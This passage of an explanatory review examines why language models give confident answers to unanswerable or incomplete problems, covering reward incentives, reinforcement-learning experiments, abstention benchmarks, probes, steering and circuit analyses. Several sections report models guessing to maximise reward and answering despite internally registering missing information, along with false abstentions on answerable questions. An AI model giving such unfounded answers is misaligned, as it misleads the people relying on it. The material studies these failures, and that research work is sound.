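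This may also affect UMWP, which took some of its answerable problems from SVAMP. A model that rightly objects that one of these problems makes no sense would lose a point for a false abstention.

The likeness to schoolchildren does show that skill at calculation doesn't guarantee attention to whether a problem makes sense. o3 solved all of a group of published problems from PISA, an international school test, on which fifteen-year-olds had averaged 41%. Its failures on the senseless problems therefore can't be due to weak arithmetic.

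Children and models may fail for different reasons. Strohmaier and colleagues argue that language models turn a text directly into a solution without forming a picture of the situation, because they produce text one piece at a time from learned probabilities. But the way models generate text can't by itself explain why they consider real-world circumstances in some problems and ignore them in others, since they generate text the same way in both cases. On problems like the one about the planks, o3 took these circumstances into account in 85% of its replies, compared with 47% for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

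A more promising explanation is that pupils and models have learned from similar exercises. Pupils learn to expect a numerical answer to a word problem, and models learn much the same from the problems researchers use on them. Of the 213 studies in the review, 146 used GSM8K, in which practically every problem has a numerical answer. However, the experiment can't test this explanation because it compared finished models and did not vary their training data.

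It also doesn't show whose drop is larger, since no children attempted these 287 problems and the 1980 figure covers only one kind of question and very young pupils. Adults can fall for a false premise too. When Kelly and colleagues had people try their tasks without looking anything up, three of the four people who answered a question about an event that had never happened named a real treaty.

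## Testing whether training and model size cause the drop

If models answer unsolvable problems because they learned from solvable ones, changing the training problems should change how often they abstain. Several groups have trained models to test this. The mechanism is easiest to see in older reading systems that pick a span from the passage, because the way they calculate an answer makes abstaining impossible.

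### Readers that have to pick a span

BiDAF produces two sets of probabilities, one for the word where the answer starts and one for the word where it ends, as Ho, Zhou and He explain in *When to Fold'em* (2021). To keep the numbers small, suppose a reader scores whole spans instead. If span *i* has the score *s*ᵢ, its probability is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

These probabilities always add up to 100%, so one span always ranks first. Three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get 67%, 24% and 9%. If the question comes with an irrelevant passage, the candidates might score only −2, −3 and −4, but the reader would still pick the first with 67% confidence, because the formula depends only on the differences between scores.

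A no-answer score *z* gives the spans something to compete with:

$$P(\text{no answer}) = \frac{e^{z}}{e^{z} + \sum_k e^{s_k}}$$

With *z* = 0, the probability of no answer is 8% for the relevant passage and 83% for the irrelevant one. The most recent reader that Ho and colleagues tested has a separate output that estimates whether the question is answerable.

Adding the no-answer score *z* doesn't help if every training question has an answer. Training then moves probability to the correct span, partly from the no-answer option. The slope of the usual training loss, −log *P*(correct span), with respect to *z* is *P*(no answer), which is always positive, so every training step lowers *z*. Only unanswerable examples raise it, which is why a reader can learn to abstain from fine-tuning on SQuAD 2.0 but not on SQuAD 1.1.

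Ho and colleagues report a best F1 of 76.3 for BiDAF on SQuAD 1.1 and 61.2 on SQuAD 2.0, and they attribute the drop to the model always finding an answer. But about half the questions in the standard SQuAD 2.0 development set are unanswerable, so a model that always picked a span could score at most about 50 on it. If they used that set, their explanation can't be quite right. Their version could probably abstain, since the code they adapted has "No-Answer" in its name.

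### When abstaining pays

In reinforcement learning, a model tries out replies, and training makes the replies that earn a reward more likely. Suppose a correct answer to an answerable problem earns 1 point, an abstention on an unanswerable one earns 1 point, and everything else earns nothing. Let *q* be the chance that a problem is answerable, judging by its text, and *c* the chance that the model solves it if so. Answering then earns *qc* on average and abstaining earns 1 − *q*, so abstaining pays when

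$$1 - q > qc, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad q < \frac{1}{1 + c}.$$

A model that solves 80% of answerable problems should abstain when *q* is below 56%. If all the training problems are answerable, *q* is always 1, so answering earns *c* and abstaining earns nothing. Even a guess with a 1% chance of success is then better than abstaining.

A few unanswerable problems may not be enough to change this. Suppose a model correctly identifies 90% of incomplete problems as incomplete, misreads 5% of complete ones as incomplete, and can solve 80% of complete ones. The table shows the average score for each reply when the model identifies a problem as incomplete, rightly or wrongly.

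| Unanswerable share of training problems | Chance that the problem is answerable after all | Answering earns | Abstaining earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1% | 85% | 0.68 | 0.15 |
| 10% | 33% | 0.27 | 0.67 |

When 1% of problems are unanswerable, most apparent gaps are false alarms, and the model scores higher by ignoring them. Abstaining starts to raise its score when the share reaches about 4%. That threshold would be higher for a model that is worse at spotting gaps. It would be about 24% if the model spotted gaps in only half of the incomplete problems and had false alarms in 20% of the complete ones.

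In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) make a related argument about tests. Most tests give a point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess with a chance of being right has a higher expected score than abstaining. Developers who want high scores therefore have a reason to prefer models that guess. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold *t*, and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. At a threshold of 75%, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with 60% confidence would lose 0.6 points on average by answering, so it should abstain.

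Penalizing wrong answers makes sense for questions whose answer the model may not know, but it may help less with questions that are missing information. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 3, a model that solves 95% of its training problems would average 0.95 − 0.05 × 3 = 0.80 points per problem by answering all of them. If those problems are all complete, the model could earn this score without learning to recognize incomplete ones.

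### Training on contest problems

To test the effect of the training problems directly, Song and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models and a Llama model by reinforcement learning on about 40,000 mathematics problems, using the same rewards as in the derivation above. In one condition all the problems were solvable, and in others a share of them came from SUM, the set of contest problems that o3-mini had made unanswerable. Every prompt included an instruction to reply "I don't know" if the model didn't know the answer, and a reply counted as a refusal only if it gave that phrase in a box.

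Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct refused 30% of the unanswerable UMWP problems before answer-only reinforcement learning and 8% after it, a drop of 22 percentage points. The training used only solvable problems. Song and colleagues call this loss the "hallucination tax" and report that refusal rates fell by more than 80% in relative terms in some cases. The training made an existing weakness worse, since the model had already failed to refuse 70% of the UMWP problems.

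The next table compares training only on solvable problems with training in which 10% of the problems were unanswerable. The accuracy column is a simple average over five sets of solvable mathematics problems.

| Model | UMWP refused | SUM refused | Accuracy on solvable problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1% → 81% | 1% → 73% | 52.8% → 50.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8% → 85% | 2% → 90% | 53.4% → 49.8% |
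| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0% → 79% | 0% → 75% | 33.8% → 31.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0% → 4% | 0% → 1% | 49.4% → 47.2% |

Three of the four models learned to refuse much more often and lost 2 to 4 points of accuracy. If GSM8K accuracy is used as a stand-in for accuracy on answerable questions, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's drop on unanswerable questions went from 82 points to zero. Models lost more accuracy on some hard problems, up to 10 points on a set from the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions. A larger loss on hard problems is expected, because the reward makes abstaining more attractive when a model is less likely to solve the problem. But the 10-point loss was in the small Qwen mathematics model, which hardly learned to refuse, so false abstentions may not explain it. That set also has only 40 problems.

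The small model did learn to refuse about 90% of unanswerable questions when they made up 30% of the training questions. It may be worse at spotting gaps, as in the example above, or it may almost never have tried "I don't know" during training, so there was nothing to reward. For the other models, a share of 1% made little difference. At a share of 50%, Qwen2.5-7B and the Llama model each lost about 10 points of accuracy.

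The refusals also spread to factual questions without a known answer, such as where all aliens are located. Qwen2.5-7B refused 94% of these after the mixed training, up from 1%. Song and colleagues take this as evidence that the models learned to reason about their own uncertainty. I doubt the result is strong evidence of that, because all the answerable questions in the experiment were mathematical. A model that learned to refuse anything that didn't look like a solvable mathematics problem would get the same score.

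### Rewarding questions and conditional answers

Song and colleagues' reward gives "I don't know" as many points as a helpful question about the missing fact. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* describes a more detailed reward. On an incomplete problem, asking for the missing premise earns 1 point, a conditional answer 0.6 and a plain abstention 0.3, while a stated assumption loses 0.3 and a false answer given without comment loses 1. About 30% of the training problems were incomplete. A language model made them by laying out each solution as a graph of steps, altering a condition that the answer depended on, and rewriting the problem to read naturally.

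The table gives each model's score on the paper's Missing-Premise Benchmark and its accuracy on GSM8K. A model that simply abstained on every Missing-Premise problem would score 50.

| Training | Qwen3-8B: score | Qwen3-8B: GSM8K | Llama 3.1 8B: score | Llama 3.1 8B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 22.8 | 83.7% | 3.3 | 80.4% |
| Solvable problems only | 8.7 | 93.9% | 6.2 | 84.2% |
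| Reward for "I don't know" | 48.7 | 88.0% | 51.3 | 83.3% |
| Reward for asking, conditioning or abstaining | 51.7 | 91.5% | 53.6 | 81.4% |

Training with either reward for recognising incomplete problems worked far better than training on solvable problems alone. The detailed reward worked slightly better than the simple one, but the benchmark's scoring gives it an edge by ranking replies in the same order as that reward. The models learned to abstain early in training, and learned more gradually to ask or give conditional answers.

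Training on solvable problems lowered Qwen3-8B's score but slightly raised the Llama model's, which was already too low to fall much. The researchers had first fine-tuned the Qwen model on their synthetic data, so the later training may have partly undone what it had just learned.

*Ask, Condition or Abstain* reports a result that conflicts with the hallucination tax. When the test prompt offered "I don't know" as a reply, training Qwen3-8B only on solvable problems raised its use of that reply from 72.6% to 74.1% on the unanswerable UMWP problems and from 45.8% to 52.1% on SUM. Song and colleagues found that training lowered abstention, and their training prompts might explain the difference. Those prompts offered "I don't know" throughout, so a model that saw only solvable problems would learn that this reply is never rewarded. *Ask, Condition or Abstain* offered it only in the test prompt.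 If that is the reason, answer-only training makes models abstain less often unprompted but doesn't necessarily destroy their ability to abstain when the prompt offers the option.

The kind of incomplete problem used in training also matters. With the same amount of data, training on problems like Ouyang's food-price problems gave a score of 15.4, compared with 47.4 for SUM and 51.7 for the paper's own problems. The food-price problems are guaranteed to be unsolvable, but they all look alike, so a model can probably learn to spot a missing link in them without learning much about other problems.

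### Twenty datasets and twenty models

Kirichenko and colleagues compared models that other groups had already trained. AbstentionBench contains more than 35,000 questions that call for abstention, drawn from 20 datasets. It includes SQuAD 2.0 and UMWP, as well as questions about unsolved problems or matters of opinion and questions with false premises. The unanswerable problems in GSM8K-Abstain keep only the final question, so the Kyle problem would be reduced to the question about the book's original price.

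A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, classified each reply as an abstention or not. Its labels matched human labels on 88% of a test sample, about the same rate as GPT-4o's. The sample came from only two models and included no replies from reasoning models or to mathematics problems, so Llama's accuracy on those kinds of replies is unknown.

The percentages below are averages over the datasets. Abstention means the share of questions calling for abstention on which the model abstained.

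| Model | Accuracy | Abstention |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B | 75% | 71% |
| s1.1 32B, made from Qwen2.5 32B | 80% | 43% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 78% | 66% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-70B, made from Llama 3.3 70B | 81% | 46% |
| GPT-4o | 75% | 69% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 77% | 67% |
| o1 | 80% | 66% |

The models date from 2024 and early 2025, so their scores are mostly of historical interest, but comparing the models within each pair is still informative. Fine-tuning for reasoning lowered abstention by 28 percentage points in one pair and 20 in the other. The widely quoted average of 24% is the mean of these two differences, so it is also in percentage points. The drop, roughly estimated as accuracy minus abstention, grew from 4 to 37 points for the Qwen pair and from 12 to 35 for the Llama pair.

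Part of the difference may come from the test procedure. If a reasoning model was still working after 4,000 tokens, the researchers cut it off and made it answer, and for s1.1 they added the words "Final Answer:". Those words probably make a model less likely to reply that there is no answer.

Scores on GSM8K-Abstain were much higher than these averages. Its unanswerable questions have all the information removed, so the omission is easy to notice. Llama 3.1 8B abstained on 91% of them and o1 on about 95%.

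#### What each training stage did

The two reasoning models in these pairs learned from written-out examples of reasoning, so these comparisons don't test the effect of reinforcement learning. The Tülu 3 models allow a more direct test because their developers published a version after each training stage. All of them start from the Llama 3.1 base models, which have only learned to continue text.

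| Stage | Abstention, 8B | Abstention, 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 44% | 49% |
| After fine-tuning on example replies | 43% | 57% |
| After training on preferred and rejected replies | 53% | 67% |
| After reinforcement learning with checkable answers | 51% | 66% |

Reinforcement learning lowered the average abstention rate by only 1 or 2 points, far less than in Song and colleagues' experiment, and preference training raised it by about 10. But on questions with missing context, the 8B model's rate fell sharply during fine-tuning on example replies, which the averages don't show. Kirichenko and colleagues suggest that the examples contained too few incomplete questions, which fits the derivation well. The Tülu training data included questions from the same source as one of the test's datasets, so some of the gains may not carry over to new questions.

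### Longer reasoning

Kirichenko and colleagues also varied how long s1.1 could reason, from 512 to 4,096 tokens. With more tokens, its accuracy on answerable problems rose, while its abstention rate fell on UMWP and didn't improve on GSM8K-Abstain. In one failure, the question gives the height of a sliding ladder's top end and asks for its speed, but omits the ladder's length and the speed of its base. s1.1 identified the missing length, tried several values, worked backwards from the multiple-choice options and picked 6√2 metres per second.

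More reasoning doesn't always have this effect. Raising o1's reasoning effort from low to high lowered its abstention rate only slightly, from 96% to 95% on GSM8K-Abstain and from 71% to 68% on a set of harder mathematics problems.

Fan and colleagues studied problems in which the missing information is less obvious. They deleted one number from each of 582 GSM8K problems and had people remove any that were still solvable. They also swapped the questions of 300 easier problems, so a story about Paco's cookies might be followed by a question about how many pencils "she" has.

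| Model | Abstained, one number missing | Abstained, swapped question | Average tokens, one number missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 55.7% | 99.0% | 838 |
| GPT-4o | 46.9% | 96.3% | 202 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 44.0% | 98.3% | 219 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 24.6% | 88.3% | 2,302 |
| o3-mini | 23.7% | 93.0% | 1,516 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 16.5% | 84.3% | 3,246 |
| s1.1-32B | 16.0% | 57.0% | 5,024 |

s1.1 again abstained 28 points less often than Qwen2.5-32B, this time with GPT-4o as the judge. That makes it unlikely that the AbstentionBench result was only an artefact of its judge or its cut-off. But o1 is a reasoning model too, and it abstained most often. Long reasoning therefore doesn't have to lower abstention. How the developers trained the model seems to matter more. The table also shows how much the size of the gap matters, since o1 abstained on about 95% of GSM8K questions with everything deleted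 and 56% with one number deleted.

DeepSeek-R1 averaged 1,226 tokens on the complete problems and 3,246 on the incomplete ones. Fan and colleagues call this overthinking. The model wrote that the problem might be unsolvable in 95.5% of its replies to the incomplete problems, on average in about the second step, but it abstained on only 16.5% of them. Fan and colleagues don't report how often it wrote this about complete problems. Reasoning models express doubts about those too, so some of these statements may be routine.

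They suspect that reinforcement learning without a length limit caused the overthinking and that other models picked it up from DeepSeek-R1's replies. To test whether models can pick it up this way, they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 50 DeepSeek-R1 replies to formulas with undefined variables, such as a request for the value of ln(*a* + *b*). Afterwards, the model wrote longer replies to GSM8K problems and abstained less often when a number was missing. But DeepSeek-R1 abstained on only 6% of those formulas, so nearly all of the 50 examples probably showed a model answering an unanswerable question. The experiment therefore can't separate the effect of long reasoning from the effect of copying false answers. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* gives some support to the suspicion about reinforcement learning. It mainly finds that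 rewarding efficient reasoning also makes models abstain better.

### Size, generation and training

Kirichenko and colleagues conclude that model size has almost no effect on abstention. Their main evidence is the Llama 3.1 family, in which the 8B, 70B and 405B models abstained on 66%, 64% and 68% of the questions. But in their Tülu results, the 70B model abstained 14 or 15 points more often than the 8B model after each of the three training stages, although both models went through the same stages.

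Later results on SQuAD 2.0 show a clear effect of model size. In *Contrastive On-Policy Distillation via Dual-Branch Supervision*, Hou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested six models on the full development set and told them to abstain if the passage didn't support an answer. About half of the questions are unanswerable, so accuracy on answerable questions is roughly twice the overall exact-match score, minus accuracy on unanswerable questions.

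| Model | Answerable accuracy, calculated | Unanswerable accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 0.6B | 39% | 31% | 9 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 65% | 56% | 9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 74% | 62% | 12 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25% | 9% | 16 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 62% | 46% | 16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65% | 70% | −5 |

The 4B Qwen3 model abstained twice as often as the 0.6B model, but it also answered many more of the answerable questions correctly, so its accuracy drop was no smaller. The smallest models may also have lost points on both answerable and unanswerable questions by failing to follow the required reply format.

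Hou and colleagues then used SQuAD 2.0 questions to train the 1.7B Qwen3 model to answer more like the 4B model and less like the 0.6B model. The 1.7B model's accuracy on unanswerable questions rose from 56% to 72%, higher than the 4B model's, and its drop shrank to about 1 point. The 3B Llama model likewise overtook the 8B one. Small models can evidently learn to abstain on this kind of question, so a lack of suitable training limited these models more than their size did.

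Differences in prompts may explain why some studies find an effect of model size and others don't. In Li and Gu's tests, the 8B Qwen3 model abstained on more unanswerable questions than the 1.7B model only when the prompt included an instruction to abstain. Most AbstentionBench questions come without such an instruction, and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1 did about equally well on that benchmark. Muhamed and colleagues listed reasons to refuse in their prompt, and the 70B version scored roughly three times as high as the 8B version. Larger models may be better at finding gaps when instructed to look for them, but no more likely to look without an instruction. Two model families don't fit this explanation. Larger Tülu models did better without an instruction, and Qwen 1.5 models of every size did badly even with the list of reasons.

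Comparing models of equal size removes size as a factor. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and the final 8B Tülu model share a base model and differ only in their later training, but Meta's version abstained on 66% of the AbstentionBench questions and the Tülu version on 51%. Liu and colleagues also found a much smaller drop for Qwen3-14B than for the older R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, but those two models differ in both generation and training, so the comparison can't show which difference reduced the drop.

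A newer model doesn't necessarily abstain better. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) reports results on *Abstain-MMMU*, a test with questions about images. In the basic condition, with a standard instruction that allowed abstention, GPT-5 scored 4.9% on the unanswerable questions and the older Qwen2.5-32B-VL scored 4.0%. GPT-5's lead was much larger in other conditions. It scored 39.0% against 8.3% with the same instruction in a condition labelled "vconf", and 37.2% against 18.2% in the basic condition with a much stronger instruction.

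## Testing whether models notice missing information

DeepSeek-R1's reasoning on the Kyle problem mentioned the missing discount, but the model still gave a false answer. GPT-4o's false answers to the longest food-price problems seem to come from not detecting the missing information at all. A model that detects missing information and answers anyway may only need a different incentive or instruction, while one that doesn't detect it has to get better at reading the problem.

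Most false answers come without any such remark, so researchers have to rely on less direct evidence. The model may not register that something is missing, or it may register this and answer anyway, perhaps because its training rewarded answers. "Register" here means only that the model's internal activations differ depending on whether the text contains enough information to answer the question, which doesn't imply awareness.

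| Test | If the model doesn't register the gap | If it registers the gap and answers anyway |
|---|---|---|
| Train a probe on the activations | The probe does no better than the wording of the questions allows | The probe separates the questions, even where the model gives false answers |
| Ask whether the text settles the question | The model is right about as often as chance | The model is usually right |
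| Strengthen the internal signal, or warn the model when a probe detects it | Abstention rises about equally on answerable and unanswerable questions | Abstention rises mainly on unanswerable questions |

Asking the model directly is the weakest of these tests, because the question may prompt it to look for missing information it would otherwise have overlooked. Both hypotheses can be true of the same model on different questions.

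### How a probe works

At each layer, a language model represents each token as a list of numbers, often several thousand of them. A probe takes the list **x** from one layer and one position in the text and calculates

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{x} + b)}}$$

where *p* is the estimated probability that the question is unanswerable. Researchers fit the weights **w** and the constant *b* on questions with known labels, leave the language model itself unchanged, and test the probe on new questions. A probe this simple can't work out the price of a sandwich. If it can tell that the price is undetermined, the language model has probably done most of the work.

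An even simpler method, which requires no fitting, is to subtract the average activations for answerable questions from the average for unanswerable ones. The further a new question's activations lie along the resulting direction, the more likely the question is to be unanswerable.

The usual measure of success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a random unanswerable question gets a higher score than a random answerable one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose a probe gives three unanswerable questions scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three answerable ones 0.45, 0.3 and 0.2. The unanswerable question scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.89.

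AUROC does not depend on the threshold for abstaining. With a threshold of 0.5, the probe classifies five of the six questions correctly. Halving every score would leave the AUROC at 0.89, but no question would reach the threshold, so the probe would miss all three unanswerable ones. Likewise, a model could have an internal signal that ranks questions well and still answer nearly all of them.

### First evidence from passages

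Slobodkin, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *The Curious Case of Hallucinatory (Un)answerability*, tested three models of 11 to 30 billion parameters on SQuAD 2.0, Natural Questions and MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. For each model and dataset, they trained a probe on the last layer's activations at the first token of the reply, using 400 answerable and 400 unanswerable questions.

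The probes could separate answerable from unanswerable questions even when the prompt didn't mention that some had no answer. A probe trained on one dataset also worked on the others. In a plot of activations from one model, Flan-UL2, the unanswerable questions it had answered formed a separate group from both the answerable questions and those on which it had abstained. That fits the second hypothesis, since a model that hadn't noticed the missing information should process such a question like an answerable one.

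A model can generate several likely replies and output only the most probable one. Slobodkin and colleagues also examined the other replies, which often included an abstention when the question was unanswerable. A hint in the prompt that a question might be unanswerable led the models to output many of these abstentions, but it lowered F1 on answerable questions by about 8 points on average.

### Interrupting a model while it works

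Researchers can also test reasoning models by stopping them partway through a reply. Liu and colleagues did this with problems from SUM, the set of edited contest problems, using cases where the models had given a false answer or run out of tokens. If a reply had run out of tokens, they interrupted it wherever the model wrote "wait". If it had given a false answer, they interrupted it at each paragraph break. At each stop, they asked the model for a final answer and, separately, for an explanation of why the problem was unanswerable.

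When interrupted, the model abstained in more than half of the unfinished replies. It also abstained in a notable share of the replies that ended in a false answer, and larger models did so more often. However, a long reply has many stopping points and therefore many chances to produce an abstention. Most of the explanations were also correct, but they are weaker evidence because the request told the model that the problem had no answer.

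Liu and colleagues next trained probes on activations from the models' written working, using 1,000 random tokens from each reply to 2,000 pairs of answerable and unanswerable SUM problems. They averaged each probe's estimates over everything the model had written so far. Accuracy rose steadily as the working went on and was mostly above 80% by the end. Over whole replies, the AUROC was between 0.88 and 0.94 on SUM and between 0.87 and 0.97 on UMWP's simpler word problems, although they had trained the probes only on SUM.

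Part of that success could come from probes detecting what the model has already written, such as a remark that the operation is undefined. Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by taking activations at the last token of the prompt, before the model had written anything. Their paper, *Knowing When Not to Answer*, shares its title with the paper on questions about images mentioned earlier. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which Liu and colleagues had also tested, they still got an AUROC of 0.87 on SUM and 0.95 on UMWP, so much of the signal is present before the model starts its working.

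#### Warning the model at the right moment

Liu and colleagues then used their probe to decide when to interrupt the model. After each segment of working, the program checks the probe's running average. If the average exceeds a threshold, the program inserts a stern instruction to make no assumptions and to reply "I don't know" if anything is missing, and cuts the working short. The table shows the results on SUM, with the change from the unmodified model in brackets.

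| Model | Unanswerable accuracy | Answerable accuracy | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 60.9% (+44.0) | 60.9% (−1.1) | 0 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 73.9% (+52.8) | 67.3% (−2.5) | −7 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 74.3% (+37.3) | 68.0% (−2.5) | −6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.3% (+28.1) | 61.6% (+0.7) | −14 |
| Qwen3-14B | 78.2% (+23.9) | 65.0% (−1.5) | −13 |

R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on 60.9% of the unanswerable problems, up from 16.9%, and lost about one point on the answerable ones. It also gave the right reason 53% of the time, up from 14%, so it wasn't just repeating "I don't know". On UMWP, accuracy on unanswerable problems rose less, by between 7 and 30 points.

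The intervention changes the text the model reads, not its activations. It therefore shows that the probe is good at identifying when to give a warning, but not that the model itself uses what the probe detects. Much of the effect came from the wording of the warning. When Liu and colleagues kept the early stop but removed the instruction, R1-Distill-Llama-8B abstained on only 26.1% of the problems and gave false answers more often than with no intervention. They didn't give the same warning at random moments, which would have shown how much the timing matters.

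A simpler way to trigger the warning doesn't require access to activations. The program repeatedly prompts the model for an interim answer and issues the warning as soon as the answer is "I don't know". This raised R1-Distill-Llama-8B's abstention rate to 53.1%, not far below the rate with the probe, but lowered its accuracy on answerable questions by nearly 4 points. R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's abstention rate reached only 41.6%, against 73.9% with the probe. That model's activations evidently contain information about answerability that its interim answers often don't reflect.

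### Splitting the choice over the model's parts

If the information is there, something must prevent it from determining the reply. In *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in ten models of 3 to 14 billion parameters from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Phi families.

They start from the moment before the model writes its first token, when it has a score for every token it could write. Seventeen tokens, such as "Unknown", "Cannot" and "Unfortunately", count as the start of an abstention, and all others as the start of an answer. The margin is the best answering score minus the best abstaining score:

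$$\Delta = z_{\text{answer}} - z_{\text{abstain}}$$

A positive margin means the model is about to answer. In 97.6% of cases, the margin's sign matched what the model then did.

The margin can be split up because a model builds its final activations by addition. Each attention head, which moves information between tokens, adds something, and so does each MLP sublayer, which processes tokens one at a time. If *v*ₖ is what part *k* contributes to the difference between the two scores, then

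$$\Delta = \kappa + \sum_k v_k$$

where κ collects a few leftover terms. Parts with a positive *v*ₖ push toward answering and parts with a negative one toward abstaining.

One SQuAD 2.0 passage describes a Scottish election in which many of Labour's key figures lost their seats. The question is, "Many of whose key figures returned to parliament?" Ministral 3B had a margin of +1.37 and replied, "Labour's key figures did not return." Nguyen and colleagues count this as a false answer, but it could be read as correcting the question's premise. Some other replies they count as failures may also be reasonable.

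The margin distinguished answerable from unanswerable questions with an average AUROC of 0.811, ranging from 0.640 for the 3B Llama model on SQuAD 2.0 to 0.913 for the 9B Qwen model on MuSiQue. Even so, the models were about to answer 27% of the unanswerable questions. The averages below, calculated from each model's results, show how much this varied between the three datasets.

| Questions | False answers | False abstentions | Drop by willingness |
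|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD 2.0 | 39% | 22% | 17 |
| MuSiQue, one supporting document removed | 10% | 42% | −32 |
| KUQ, questions whose answer nobody knows | 33% | 24% | 9 |

Across the three datasets, false abstentions were slightly more common than false answers, and on MuSiQue the models abstained far too often, so these figures don't suggest a general bias toward answering. A stricter threshold for answering would mostly replace false answers with false abstentions. For the 3B Llama model on SQuAD 2.0, the margin ranks questions only a little better than chance, so a weak signal seems to be at least as much of a problem as a failure to act on it.

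#### Early and late contributions

To find the parts that matter most, Nguyen and colleagues put an adjustable gate on each of 72 to 87 promising parts per model. They tuned the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, once while pushing all the gates open and once while pushing them all shut. Their "Commit-Abstain Circuit" consists of the parts whose gates stayed open when pushed shut, called commitment-promoting, and those whose gates stayed shut when pushed open, called abstention-promoting. The circuit contains 2% to 12% of a model's parts.

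The parts of the model that promote commitment to an answer tend to be in earlier layers. The running total of contributions favours answering through the first 80% of the model's depth, whether the model ends up abstaining or giving a false answer. After that, the total falls sharply when the model abstains, but when it gives a false answer, the total keeps rising until about 90% and then falls too little to make it abstain. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that a commitment to answering builds up early and that the later correction is often too weak to reverse it.

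The layer-by-layer totals support this account, but the names of the parts are misleading. The procedure labels each part by the kind of question on which it adds more to the margin, regardless of whether it pushes toward answering or abstaining. In the paper's example, a part that adds 0.3 on answerable questions and 1.5 on unanswerable ones counts as abstention-promoting, although it pushes toward answering in both cases. A part that subtracts 2 on unanswerable questions, pushing toward abstaining, and has no effect on answerable ones would count as commitment-promoting.

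This may explain a result that Nguyen and colleagues call counterintuitive. When they removed the commitment-promoting parts, the models switched from abstaining to answering on 31.7% of all test questions and switched the other way on only 3.4%. If those parts simply promoted answering, removing them should have made the models abstain more. Amplifying them up to threefold did have the expected effect, raising false answers from 29.6% to 41.8%, while amplifying the abstention-promoting parts lowered false answers to 19.7%. The circuit clearly affects the decision, but it is too simple to say that its early parts promote answers and its late parts promote abstention.

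The circuit's contributions also contain more information than the margin does. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on them, and it correctly decided whether to answer in 81.4% of cases, compared with 69.2% for the sign of the margin. Training it on an equal number of parts from outside the circuit gave no real improvement. On SQuAD 2.0 alone, some of the models' errors seem to come from ignoring available information, but even the classifier was right on only 74.5% of the questions.

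### Changing the signal directly

Slobodkin and colleagues point out that information can be present in a model's activations without affecting its replies. A probe can't show whether that information affects the replies. Researchers can test this by steering, which means adding a direction to the activations while the model writes and seeing whether the replies change.

Du and Hu tested models on mathematics and code problems that break a formal rule, such as the Python expression (1).startswith("1"), which produces an error because numbers have no startswith function. In 11 models of 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction in the model's internal activations separated possible from impossible problems before the model had written anything, with an average AUROC of 0.939. It worked about as well in models without instruction training. Problem difficulty doesn't explain the result,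 since the same method separated hard problems from easy ones with an AUROC of only 0.61.

They then steered four of the models by adding or subtracting the direction, and compared the effect with that of a random direction of equal size. In a 7B Mistral model, adding the direction on sound problems raised the share it treated as invalid by 33 to 35 percentage points more than adding the random one did. When they subtracted it on impossible problems that the model had rejected, the model answered 38 to 44 points more of them. Adding and subtracting also both worked well on code problems in two other models, but neither worked on mathematics in Qwen3-14B. Strong steering often produced broken text.

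The direction was almost unrelated to the one that controls refusals of harmful requests. Their average cosine similarity was 0.087, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means right angles. Du and Hu infer that the models represent the impossibility but their trained refusal mechanism doesn't respond to it. Other mechanisms for abstaining might respond, and Du and Hu tested only a few.

Impossible problems aren't missing information, so these results are only indirect evidence about the drop in accuracy. Du and Hu included pairs from SQuAD 2.0 as a boundary test and didn't base any main conclusion on them. Adding the direction to answerable questions increased abstention by only 4 to 24 points more than adding a random direction did. They couldn't measure the effect of subtracting it from unanswerable questions, because the four models had originally abstained on just 0, 1, 2 and 4 of those.

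Some steering evidence also comes from reading questions. In *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, Lavi, Milo and Geva subtracted average activations to find directions for unanswerable questions in two open-weight models. Wagner (2026) reports in *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* that they also used these directions to change how often the models abstained. But adding a direction shows only that a strong enough signal can change the reply. Du and Hu instead removed the signal from questions on which the model already abstained, which is a better test of whether the model normally relies on it.

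### Missing information or telltale wording

A probe may have learned to recognise the style of unanswerable questions. Wagner tested this on SelfAware, which mixes factual questions with ones that have no definite answer, such as whether people invented mathematics or discovered it. In five models of 2 to 14 billion parameters, probes separated the two kinds with an AUROC between 0.97 and 0.99. But a classifier given only which words each question contained, without activations, reached 0.87. Philosophical questions use different words from trivia questions, so most of the probes' success could come from vocabulary.

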